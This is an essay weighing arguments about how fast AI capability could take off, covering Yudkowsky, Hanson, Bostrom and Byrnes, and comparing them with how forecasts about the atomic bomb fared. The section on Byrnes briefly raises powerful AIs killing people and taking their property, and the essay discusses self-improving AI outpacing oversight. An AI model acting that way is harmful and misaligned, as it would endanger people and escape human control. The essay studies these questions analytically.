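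The Lucas critique shows that the old trend may fail, but not by how much or even in which direction. In Lucas's own case, the change made the outcome worse than the trend implied. Yudkowsky therefore needs a separate argument that AI would speed progress up beyond the trend.

The critique also fits Hanson's growth modes less well than it fits Moore's law. His hunting mode began about two million years ago, and brains grew considerably while it lasted, yet output took more than 200,000 years to double. In his economic record, growth accelerated greatly with farming and again with industry, while the brain barely changed. This supports Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge and a larger community of innovators can greatly speed up growth without smarter individuals. Yudkowsky can reply that natural selection improved brains extremely slowly, and that the hunters could not use what they learned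 to redesign themselves.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky proposed asking about returns on investment instead of extrapolating. A mind can work on getting larger or faster hardware or on improving its own methods of thinking. These improvements let it do more work, which it can put into further improvements. He calls the gain from this the return on cognitive reinvestment. Asking how large that return is is much like asking how much each of Good's machines improves on the last.

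The case for low returns is that many problems need exponentially more work for each equal step forward, so the gain is roughly the logarithm of the work. An AI that puts 100 units of work into improving itself gains 4.6 units. If it puts in 104.6 units, it gains 4.65, and another round adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". If returns are slightly above break-even, AI gradually speeds up the economy as it takes over more of the work. He calls this "combustion" and attributes it to Hanson. An "explosion" requires large, fast returns, for example from rewriting software or renting computers instead of building chip factories.

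History provides examples of several of these patterns, as the following cases from Yudkowsky's paper show.

| Process | What went in | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs on better hardware | Exponentially more computing power | A steady rise in Elo rating |
| Computer chips | Exponentially more research spending | Computing power that grew exponentially, and faster than the spending |
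| Evolution of the human brain | Roughly steady natural selection | Large gains in ability, with no obvious slowdown |
| Recent science | Exponentially more papers | Perhaps only constant yearly progress |

Yudkowsky thinks a good theory of how intelligence turns into results has to fit all of these cases, not just the one that looks most like AI, because all of them happened. He suggests that each side write down its return curves formally, so that historical data can rule some of them out. He calls the subject microeconomics because he thinks an AI deciding how to invest in itself resembles existing problems in economics more than those in physics or computer science. He accepts economic reasoning in general, but objects to extending a growth curve without a theory of what produced it.

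In his informal version of the theory, he expects an AI to gain least from investing in more copies of itself, more from a larger or faster mind, and most from a better design. Speed helps more than numbers because one fast worker can do the jobs of ten slow ones in turn, while ten slow workers can't always split up a job whose steps must happen in order. Greater numbers also can't always make up for lesser ability, since no number of chimpanzees could replace a human researcher.

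On this view, Hanson's model of simulated brains omits the most important effects, because in it firms copy human-level minds without improving them. Hanson replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky printed, that he doesn't consider a factor negligible just because he leaves it out of a formal model, since all models leave out important things. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission made Hanson's estimates predictably too low. He also conceded that his own comparison of larger brains with more researchers involves "considerable handwaving".

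In a comment on *AI Go Foom*, Yudkowsky uses a wheelbarrow to illustrate how the feedback changes the curve. Someone who pushes a wheelbarrow at one metre per second covers ten metres in ten seconds. If its speed in metres per second instead always equals its distance in metres, a wheelbarrow that starts at the one-metre mark reaches about 22 kilometres in the same time. He thinks human intelligence is like the first wheelbarrow, because natural selection pushed it along from outside, and self-improving AI would be like the second. He expects the AI's progress to be nearly flat below some threshold and explosive above it.

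Hanson noticed that the objection then depends on which innovations count as improvements to the process of innovation itself. A better plough raises output once, while a better way of doing research may raise output faster every year. Growth economists already study this difference closely, so Hanson wanted to compare Yudkowsky's distinction with theirs.

### How far the evidence from brains reaches

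Yudkowsky's best evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. He imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew as their design improved. This resembles what economists call the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps can lead people to buy so much more light that they spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more valuable.

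He also points out that getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Each step took very roughly two million years. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, we might expect the later step to have taken far longer.

This evidence does rule something out. If every equal gain in intelligence needed ten times as much hardware, human brains could not have come so far with a fourfold increase. But it supports rapid self-improvement much less well, for several reasons:

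- Size and design changed together, so nobody can tell how much a larger brain of the same design would have gained. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference from chimpanzees lies in design.
- Among living people, brain size has a correlation of about 0.3 with measured IQ. That accounts for only about 9% of the variation, and childhood nutrition could explain part of it.
- Natural selection rewards surviving children, not intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who had only one child.
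- Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, which suggests that selection for larger brains has recently been weak. Difficult births may be part of the reason.

Humans may instead have made one great gain, the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations, and larger brains then became useful because there was more to learn. An AI trained on human knowledge would already have that ability, so it could not make the same gain again. Yudkowsky lists this among the questions a fuller analysis has to answer. Another is selection bias, because on planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is around to notice how hard it was to evolve.

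The evidence is still a problem for people who think a hard takeoff is impossible. A reader commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* points out that some of their arguments would also show that humans could never have far surpassed other animals. One could have argued that chimpanzee brains were already efficient and that intelligence improves smoothly with computation. Anyone who makes such arguments needs to explain the human case. But our ancestors took millions of years to get there, and we can't infer from fossils how long a machine would take.

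### Bostrom's formula and Hanson's replies

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question of returns into a short formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom argued that optimisation power could rise sharply once the AI did most of the work of improving itself, and that recalcitrance might be low at that point.

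Suppose 100 units of effort meet a recalcitrance of 10, so ability rises by 10 points a year. If the AI's own work raises the effort to 1,000 and recalcitrance stays the same, ability rises by 100 points a year. If recalcitrance also rises to 100, ability still rises by only 10 points a year. The formula allows both results. It would also fit any past record, because nobody measures recalcitrance separately and we can always calculate it afterwards from the effort and the progress. To forecast, we would need to know beforehand how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

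Jones's equation has the same form. In the notation given earlier, L^λ is the optimisation power, and A^(β−1)/δ is the recalcitrance. The difference is that economists can estimate λ and β from data and find out if they were wrong.

Hanson has long made a similar complaint. In 2008 he called earlier accounts of hard takeoff "pretty hand-wavy" compared with a normal argument about economic growth. In a passage from *Test Near, Apply Far* that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson says that inventing new theories is far too easy, and that we should insist they "first show their value nearby". A theory that we can test only on superintelligence doesn't meet that standard, because we haven't yet been able to test it.

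Hanson's other main reply is that ability comes from many parts. In the 2008 posts he imagined UberTool, a company that improves a set of tools, uses them to improve one another, keeps the results to itself and then comes to dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing, years ahead of everyone else. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even seeing modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community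 of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's output fed back too weakly into his team's ability to produce more. A simple calculation supports him. If better tools had eliminated a tenth of the team's work, the team would have got only about 11% more done. Neither man's theory predicts a takeover from a gain that small, so the case doesn't help us choose between them, but it does show that owning tools that improve other tools is not enough for a takeover.

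Hanson made the argument again after reading Bostrom's book, in the 2014 post *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He takes "intelligence" to be a name for being good at many mental tasks through having many good mental parts, so there is no single place to improve it. He compares the hard-takeoff story to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and involves iron and coal, and who might then imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and threatening the townspeople with it. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. *Conflicting Abstractions*, written soon afterwards, treats the dispute as one in which concepts from economics and from computing give different answers about how fast a small project can grow.

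This reply depends partly on a technical question, whether a mind consists of thousands of separately improved parts or mostly of one general method, and we can't answer that from growth statistics. If Hanson is right that minds have many such parts, gains should spread across many firms, and the economic record is a reasonable guide. If minds rely mostly on one general method, a single project could gain a great deal from improving it.

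### Byrnes on the training of economists

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has revived both parts of Yudkowsky's case. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), he argues that economists' habits of thought mislead them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means a combination of chips, software and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding companies, doing research and learning new skills.

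His first complaint is that economists divide production into labour and capital. Because AGI isn't human, they class it as capital, like injection-moulding machines, although it would behave much more like labour. He also thinks economists treat GDP as a measure of how much the world changes, and that they think too much about trade and too little about the possibility that powerful AIs would kill people and take their property.

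Byrnes's most interesting argument is that AGI workers would have no equilibrium price. When more human workers arrive, they compete for jobs, but they also create jobs by adding demand and starting businesses. When firms make more of a product, they usually learn to make it more cheaply. AGI would combine these effects. Suppose a machine worker costs $50,000 to build and earns $100,000 a year after expenses. Within a year its earnings can pay for two more, so the number of workers triples. If the extra workers find plenty to do and practice makes them cheaper to build, growth is even faster the next year.

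A commenter under the post replied that there is an equilibrium at every moment. A market is in equilibrium when buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer at the current price, which can be true even while quantities and prices grow very fast. Economists have plenty of models of growing markets. The commenter also pointed out that chips and electricity could limit growth. In the example above, if chip production can grow by only 30% a year and every machine worker needs the same number of chips, the number of machine workers also ends up growing by 30% a year, however profitable they are.

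Byrnes accepted much of this but expected shortages not to last. He argued that AGI could redesign products to avoid scarce parts, and that brains prove human-level thinking needs no rare materials. The commenter answered that a major redesign probably takes many steps that must happen in sequence. By then they were arguing about how quickly industry can expand production, a question that economists and engineers can both help answer.

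Economists can model AGI as labour. Hanson had done so by 1998, in a model where firms turn computers directly into skilled workers and the economy doubles within months. Several commenters thought the main disagreement was about what AI will be able to do. Byrnes said he was complaining about economists who never consider the possibility of AGI, not those who understand its consequences but don't expect it soon. He thinks economists' training contributes to this blind spot. His evidence is conversations with economists and examples of their writing, which can't show how common the blind spot is or whether economics courses cause it.

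### A takeoff from a cheap new design

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extends the objection to trends within AI. Most forecasts now assume that developers will reach superhuman AI by improving large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text and then trained further on other tasks. Byrnes thinks LLMs will never reach that level, and he expects researchers to find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. If he is right, forecasters can learn little about that algorithm from the measured relation between computing power and performance in LLMs.

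Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he considers a fairly uniform learning system that starts out almost random. With this same design, people learned to farm, write software and build rockets, although evolution never selected anyone for those tasks. The description of the design also has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack.

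From this he guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. He also guesses that once the new design does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. The takeoff would then be sharp even if the AI never improved itself, because human researchers could finish the work before anyone put an early version to use, and economic data would give almost no warning.

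The cortex shows that an efficient design exists, but not that people can develop it quickly. A short description can be very hard to find, and nervous systems took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The range of 0 to 30 person-years also includes takeoffs that aren't hard. At the upper end, a team of ten would need three years, while a hundred people would need less than four months if they could divide the work perfectly.

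Another reason for doubt is that first versions of a technology usually work badly. If early brain-like systems have poor memories or learn unreliably, developers may spend years fixing them, and rivals would have time to notice. Byrnes's argument depends on these faults being few or easy to fix. A new design would also arrive when enormous numbers of chips already exist. Large laboratories could therefore scale up a promising idea very quickly, but they could also overtake the small team that discovered it.

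The huge investment in LLMs is mild evidence against Byrnes. Suppose such investment was twice as likely if takeoff will be gradual as if it will come suddenly from a new design. Then someone who gave sudden takeoff a 50% chance should lower that to 33%, and someone who gave it 90% should lower that to 82%. Byrnes's view that LLMs will fall short is easier to test. He wrote in June 2025 that we would probably find out quite soon whether it is right, and he accepts that he could be wrong.

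The objection he takes most seriously, which he associates with Christiano, is that somebody would already have found a much better design if one were possible. He answers that hard problems can have simple solutions. Mathematicians have not proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize, but the proof may be short. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but thousands of well-funded researchers were not looking for either one. Chain reactions are the closest match, because they released energy on a new scale and depended on a physical fact that scientists had just discovered.

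## What was forecast about the atomic bomb, and by what method

People who expect a hard takeoff often cite the atomic bomb, because studying earlier explosives could not have shown that such a bomb was possible. If the comparison holds, forecasters should ask how thinking machines work and give little weight to economic trends. Physicists, engineers and officers made many forecasts before 1945 and often recorded their reasons, so we can check how well each method did. Before 1939, expertise in nuclear physics helped much less than the comparison suggests. After that, it helped a great deal with some questions and very little with others.

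### Forecasts before fission

Physicists knew from about 1903 that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) collects four decades of predictions about whether anyone would release it. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives, possibly lacking only a detonator. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky thought people would certainly control atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected this, but only after travel to the moon. They all knew roughly how much energy atoms contained, but nobody knew how to release it, so they could only guess at the date.

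Ernest Rutherford, who led the nuclear physics laboratory at Cambridge, had a quantitative reason to doubt that atomic energy could be put to use. In 1932 two of his colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experiment used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.

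People usually repeat the remark without its qualification. *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian two days after the speech, already left it out. But another record of the speech has Rutherford doubting that people would ever control atomic energy to a commercially useful extent, so it is unclear how much he meant to rule out. He was more precise in a lecture in January 1936, when he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if somebody could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy. That was the right condition, although he knew of no process that met it.

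Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the moonshine speech and thought of such a process. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the neutrons would multiply without any machine to supply them. In the famous story, which rests on his memory decades later, Szilard had this idea in September 1933 as a traffic light changed. Badash and colleagues suggest that he turned to neutrons after visiting Rutherford's laboratory, where he had proposed a chain reaction with charged particles and was received coldly.

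Szilard had the right mechanism but no element that would make it work. He favoured beryllium, because published atomic masses implied that its nucleus would release energy if it broke up. But the published mass of helium was wrong, and breaking up beryllium uses energy. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Indium, another candidate, also failed, and in the last days of 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Two chemists in Berlin were then writing up their discovery of uranium fission, which made the patent valuable. A month later Szilard cabled the Admiralty to ignore his request.

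The Soviet physicist Lev Landau made perhaps the best forecast of the period. In 1934 he was asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction. He answered that it seemed so with charged particles, but that one would be "all set" if somebody found a neutron reaction that released more neutrons. He gave no date or probability. Niels Bohr, the leading theorist of the atom, said in 1936 that nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned.

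Bohr and Rutherford understood the nucleus as well as anyone alive, but their forecasts were hardly better than extrapolating from past failures. Badash and colleagues explain that even the optimists were hoping for improvements to known processes. In forty years of experiments, physicists had only seen nuclei lose fragments no larger than a helium nucleus. They were in effect taking an outside view, forecasting from the reactions they had already seen, and nobody expected a nucleus to break in half. Yet they already had the mass data to work out that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy.

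### The first year after the discovery

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out why. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can stretch and break in two like a drop of liquid, a process Frisch called fission. Each fission releases about 200 million electronvolts, whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release only a few.

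A chain reaction now depended on whether the splitting nucleus also released neutrons. By April 1939, groups in Paris and New York had measured averages between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission, and the modern value is about 2.5. Physicists had a usable estimate of fission's most important constant within four months of learning that the process existed.

Enrico Fermi, who had done more neutron experiments than almost anyone, was doubtful at first. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Fermi answered a question about chain reactions with "Nuts!" and then explained that he meant a remote possibility, about 10%. In the account by Badash and colleagues, Fermi said "Nuts!" to Szilard around 1 February, when Szilard proposed that physicists keep their results secret. The two accounts may describe the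 same episode. The 10% is an anecdote, not a recorded forecast, but in both accounts Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely before anyone had counted the neutrons. By March, when there was evidence that neutrons were released, he agreed to hold back publication for a time.

Bohr objected that a bomb would take too much industrial effort. In February he had argued that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a form, or isotope, that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so separating the two is extremely difficult. In April he told colleagues at Princeton that nobody could separate enough uranium-235, and that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." He was right about the physics and about the enormous effort, which eventually cost the United States two billion dollars, but he wrongly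 assumed that no country would undertake it.

Some of the other arguments against a bomb were weaker. Frisch at first reasoned that uranium ore lies in the ground without exploding, so fission must release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Rutherford had been reassured for years by a similar argument, that if atoms could blow up the planet, they would have done so long ago. Both inferred what engineers could build from what had already happened in nature, but uranium-235 does not occur there in purified form.

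Experts still disagreed after the neutron counts. The British physicist George Thomson gave a power source an even chance and thought an explosive far less likely. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, did not think anyone could make a bomb. Szilard expected a bomb too heavy for an aircraft, and the letter he drafted for Albert Einstein to send to President Roosevelt that August warned of one that a boat might carry into a port. The *New York Times* writer William Laurence overestimated the bomb's power, claiming that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide.

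The uncertainty lasted into 1940. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American account, quotes a judgment that experiments that spring had not definitely proved a chain reaction possible and were even further from disproving it. The scientists therefore recommended better measurements of the nuclear constants and tests on blocks of uranium and carbon.

### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 80

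In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Others had mostly considered ordinary uranium and slow neutrons. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) showed that a bomb using slow neutrons would be no more powerful than ordinary explosives. Each round of fission would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, giving the hot uranium time to expand and let the neutrons escape. In pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could sustain the chain reaction, and each round would take a few billionths of a second.

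Neutrons cause fission throughout a lump of uranium but escape through its surface. A small lump has a lot of surface for its volume, so it loses too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which fission produces just enough neutrons to replace those lost. To calculate it, Frisch and Peierls needed the fission cross-section, which is the effective target area a nucleus presents to a neutron. Nobody had measured it for fast neutrons in uranium-235, so they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres. With that value, a neutron travels an average of 2.6 centimetres before it hits a nucleus. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams.

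The critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, more than 80 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) traces the error to the assumed cross-section, and argues that the guess was not unreasonable at the time. If the cross-section is half as large, neutrons travel twice as far, so the critical radius doubles and the mass rises eightfold. The real cross-section is only about an eighth of what they assumed, and correcting that alone would raise their answer about 500-fold, to some 300 kilograms. Two other errors partly offset this one. Uranium metal is denser than they assumed, and many neutrons bounce off nuclei and stay inside the sphere for longer.

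The forecast was still right on the most important point, that an aircraft could carry the bomb. People had been thinking of tons of uranium, and an aircraft can carry 50 kilograms as well as it can carry 600 grams. But a more accurate estimate might have discouraged the authors. They thought 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, one kilogram would take ten days and 50 kilograms over 16 months.

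### From physics to factories

The memorandum led the British government to set up a committee of scientists under the code name MAUD. The MAUD Committee (1941) said that it had started "with more skepticism than belief" and had changed its mind as the evidence came in. It could not test the main principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass would not explode, so it based its case on calculations from measured constants. The committee was confident about the physics, but for the date it relied on estimates from two industrial firms and assumed that no major difficulty "of an entirely unforeseen character" would arise.

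| | MAUD forecast, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in one bomb | 25 lb (11 kg) | About 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons |
| Material for the first bomb | End of 1943 | July 1945 |
| Cost | £5 million for a separation plant | $2 billion for the whole American project |

£5 million was then about $20 million, so the American figure is about 100 times larger. The two are not fully comparable, because the American figure also covers plutonium, laboratories and bomb design. But about 90% of the American money went on factories and bomb material, so most of the gap is real. The governments were partly responsible for the delay, since the committee had warned that any wait before building the factories would delay the bomb by the same amount of time.

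The report changed expectations in the United States. According to OSTI, the US energy department's information office, the research chief Vannevar Bush then asked for a new review of the critical mass and destructive power of a bomb, partly to check the British results. The debate had moved from whether a bomb was possible, the question in 1939, to mostly how soon someone could build one.

Forecasts of when the bomb would be ready became accurate only near the end of the project. The US Army's history, *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, says that at the end of 1944 nobody could estimate the date accurately or guarantee that the bomb would work. Yet around that time General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected the first uranium bomb about 1 August 1945, and an aircraft dropped it on 6 August. Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that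 he did not think this design needed a full test. The other design, which squeezes plutonium with ordinary explosives, had run into scientific difficulties, and Groves lowered his forecast of its power. *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988) says that when scientists tested it in July, it worked more efficiently than many had predicted.

### The explosives expert

Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to Roosevelt and then to Truman, still doubted in 1945 that the bomb would work. Digital History's *Decision Making* quotes him as telling Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The quote comes from recollection, so its wording may not be exact. Quotewise, a quotation website and a weak source, has a passage in which Leahy admits the error and blames his long experience with explosives in the Navy, where he once headed the Bureau of Ordnance. If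 the passage is genuine, he used the wrong reference class, because he judged an atomic bomb by his experience with chemical explosives, which release energy by rearranging atoms without changing their nuclei.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) measures how far the bomb departed from the trend in earlier explosives. It compares explosives by how much TNT it takes to match a kilogram of each. On this measure, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki was a sudden jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

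Gunpowder is about half as powerful as TNT, and the best chemical explosive before the bomb was about 1.8 times as powerful. That is less than a fourfold gain in some 1,100 years, or roughly one doubling every 600 years. The Nagasaki bomb was equal to about 4,500 times its own weight in TNT, a gain of about 11 more doublings, which would have taken almost 7,000 years at the old rate. This figure depends heavily on how slow the earlier progress was, since even an explosive twice as powerful as its predecessor would count as a jump of 600 years. AI Impacts also tried a straight-line trend, and an exponential one that ignored gunpowder, and the jump was still more than 3,000 years.

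The result is very different for cost.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, average with development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

AI Impacts finds no clear gain in explosive power per dollar in 1946, but calls the evidence weak. The $16,800 figure is based on an anecdote in which a pilot tells an admiral before take-off that the bomb cost about $25 million. The $400 figure is a rough estimate for much later weapons. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the material, while the nuclear figures cover the whole weapon. AI Impacts also has no long series of explosives prices, so it can't tell whether costs departed from a trend.

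The MAUD Committee expected the new explosive to be considerably cheaper than conventional explosives. By its figures, one year's output from the plant would have the explosive power of 65,000 tons of TNT. Even if the whole cost of the plant were charged to that year, the explosive would cost £77 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $5,000 in 2014 dollars. The committee forecast the bomb's feasibility much better than the cost of its explosive power.

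Cost per ton also leaves out how much damage each flight can do, which matters to an air force. The area that a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, so a single explosion of 20,000 tons destroys about as much as 740 one-ton bombs. If a bomber carries five tons, one aircraft with an atomic bomb replaces about 150 others. A forecaster could therefore have found an enormous jump in power per kilogram, a large one in damage per flight, and possibly none in power per dollar. Anyone who cites the bomb as a precedent for sudden progress has to say which of these measures is the right comparison for AI.

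AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction. The size of the gap supports this. A uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts, while a TNT molecule of nearly the same weight releases about 10, a 20-million-fold difference. The Nagasaki bomb achieved only a small part of this increase because most of its plutonium did not fission and most of its weight was casing and ordinary explosives. But the energy gap had been known since 1903, and knowing about it had not helped anyone make an explosive. The chain reaction made the energy available, and Frisch and Peierls had shown that a chain reaction that was too slow would waste nearly all of it.

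### How fast a chain reaction grows

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to the reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Its multiplication factor is usually given as 1.0006, meaning that 10,000 fissions led on average to 10,006 in the next generation. At that rate, the reactor's power doubled about every two minutes.

At 0.06% growth per generation, the power takes about 1,155 generations to double. In a pile of uranium and graphite, most neutrons cause the next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all neutrons were that fast, the power would double in 1.2 seconds, and nobody could have controlled the pile by hand. But about 0.65% of the neutrons appear late, from the decay of fission fragments, with an average delay of about 13 seconds. These delayed neutrons raise the average generation time to about 0.085 seconds, so doubling takes 98 seconds. A fuller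 calculation, which treats short and long delays separately, gives about 80 seconds. The reported two minutes is roughly right, though with these constants a growth factor of 1.0004 per generation would fit it slightly better than 1.0006.

The table compares the pile with the bombs that Frisch and Peierls considered.

| System | What sets the pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pile at 1.0006 | Delayed neutrons | About 80 seconds |
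| The same pile if no neutrons were late | Prompt neutrons, 0.001 seconds per generation | 1.2 seconds |
| Pile at 1.01 | Prompt neutrons | 0.2 seconds |
| Bomb with slow neutrons | At least 0.0001 seconds to grow 2.7-fold | At least 0.00007 seconds |
| Bomb with fast neutrons | 2.6 billionths of a second per generation | 2.6 billionths of a second |

Below a factor of about 1.0065, the reaction in the pile needs the delayed neutrons to keep growing, so they limit how fast it grows. Above that, the prompt neutrons alone are enough. Raising the factor from 1.0006 to 1.01, an increase of less than 1%, makes the power double about 400 times faster.

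In a recollection on Web of Stories, a physicist remembers Szilard explaining that repeated doubling turns one neutron into a thousand after ten steps and a million after twenty. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains enough nuclei for about 80 doublings, which take a fifth of a millionth of a second. In a fast-neutron bomb, the last ten doublings release 99.9% of the energy.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim that output can stay negligible until shortly before it becomes enormous. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that an almost critical pile existed "one hour earlier" than the first critical one. The investors in Christiano's argument could not have made money from it in that hour.

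But Fermi was not surprised. If a neutron source sits inside a pile whose factor, k, is below 1, each neutron it emits leads to a total of 1/(1−k) neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. The neutron count shoots up without much warning, but one divided by the count falls steadily towards zero, which it reaches when the pile becomes critical. Fermi's team followed a quantity of this kind as they stacked the layers and knew roughly which layer would be enough. They had also watched the factor improve for more than a year. Fermi's estimate for a very large pile rose from about 0.87 in 1941 to just above 1 by the summer of 1942, as suppliers delivered purer graphite and uranium.

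The success in Chicago came from both extrapolating measurements and understanding the mechanism. Extrapolating power output would not have helped. The scientists needed nuclear theory to identify the neutron multiplication factor as the quantity to plot and 1 as the value to watch for.

### Rivals and power stations

After 1945 the American government, at least, knew the constants, but forecasts still went wrong, including those of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Soviet physicists understood the principle early. Igor Tamm reportedly told students in 1939 that a fission bomb could destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres. Bush warned the Secretary of War in 1944 that the American and British monopoly could not last more than three or four years, according to Notre Dame Magazine's *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*. Groves, who knew more than almost anyone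 about building a bomb, said the Soviets might need up to twenty years. In July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five years after Bush's warning and four after Hiroshima. Bush's forecast was a little too early and Groves's was far too late, although both men knew the same physics. The date depended on uranium ore, on how fast a damaged economy could build factories, and on how much Soviet spies had learned. More than eighty years after the Chicago pile, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although the basic physics has been public for most of that time. Cost, industry and politics mostly explain why some countries that could work out how a bomb functions don't own one.

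Forecasts about nuclear power failed in a different way, by underestimating its cost. The Chicago pile proved that a controlled reaction was possible, and commercial stations followed in the 1950s. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, became known for predicting electricity too cheap to meter. Historians disagree about whether he meant fission or fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which still powers no commercial station. Neither has produced electricity that cheap. American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their first estimates. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion, against an early estimate of about $14 billion, and started up roughly seven years late.

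Badash and colleagues note the irony that Szilard, who first explained fission's importance to Strauss in January 1939, did not expect nuclear power to be worth its cost. Nuclear constants could not have settled that question, because the answer depends on concrete, skilled labour, interest rates, safety rules and the price of coal and gas. Economists study such things, and past construction projects would have been a better guide to them than the energy in a uranium nucleus.

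### Whether AI has comparable constants

In the nuclear case, different methods worked for different questions. Physicists could predict little about a bomb until they knew the mechanism. Once they had also measured a few quantities, they could predict that a bomb would work and roughly how large it would be, without having seen one. They still could not predict when a country would build one or what it would cost.

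The numbers were useful because they didn't vary with scale or place. Each fission of uranium-235 releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, whether in a speck or in a bomb, so physicists could measure this constant on a tiny sample and use it to calculate something a billion times larger. AI researchers have found regularities that look somewhat similar, such as the steady fall in a language model's prediction errors as its training computation grows. But these regularities apply to a particular kind of system, and a new design can change them. They are also about how well a model predicts text, and nobody has a formula for calculating a model's ability to do research from its prediction error.

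The closest equivalent to the multiplication factor would be how much one round of AI improvement adds to the next. In Jones's equation, that amount depends on elasticities that differ between fields of research. The generation time also varies, from seconds to decades, so neither is a constant in the physicist's sense.

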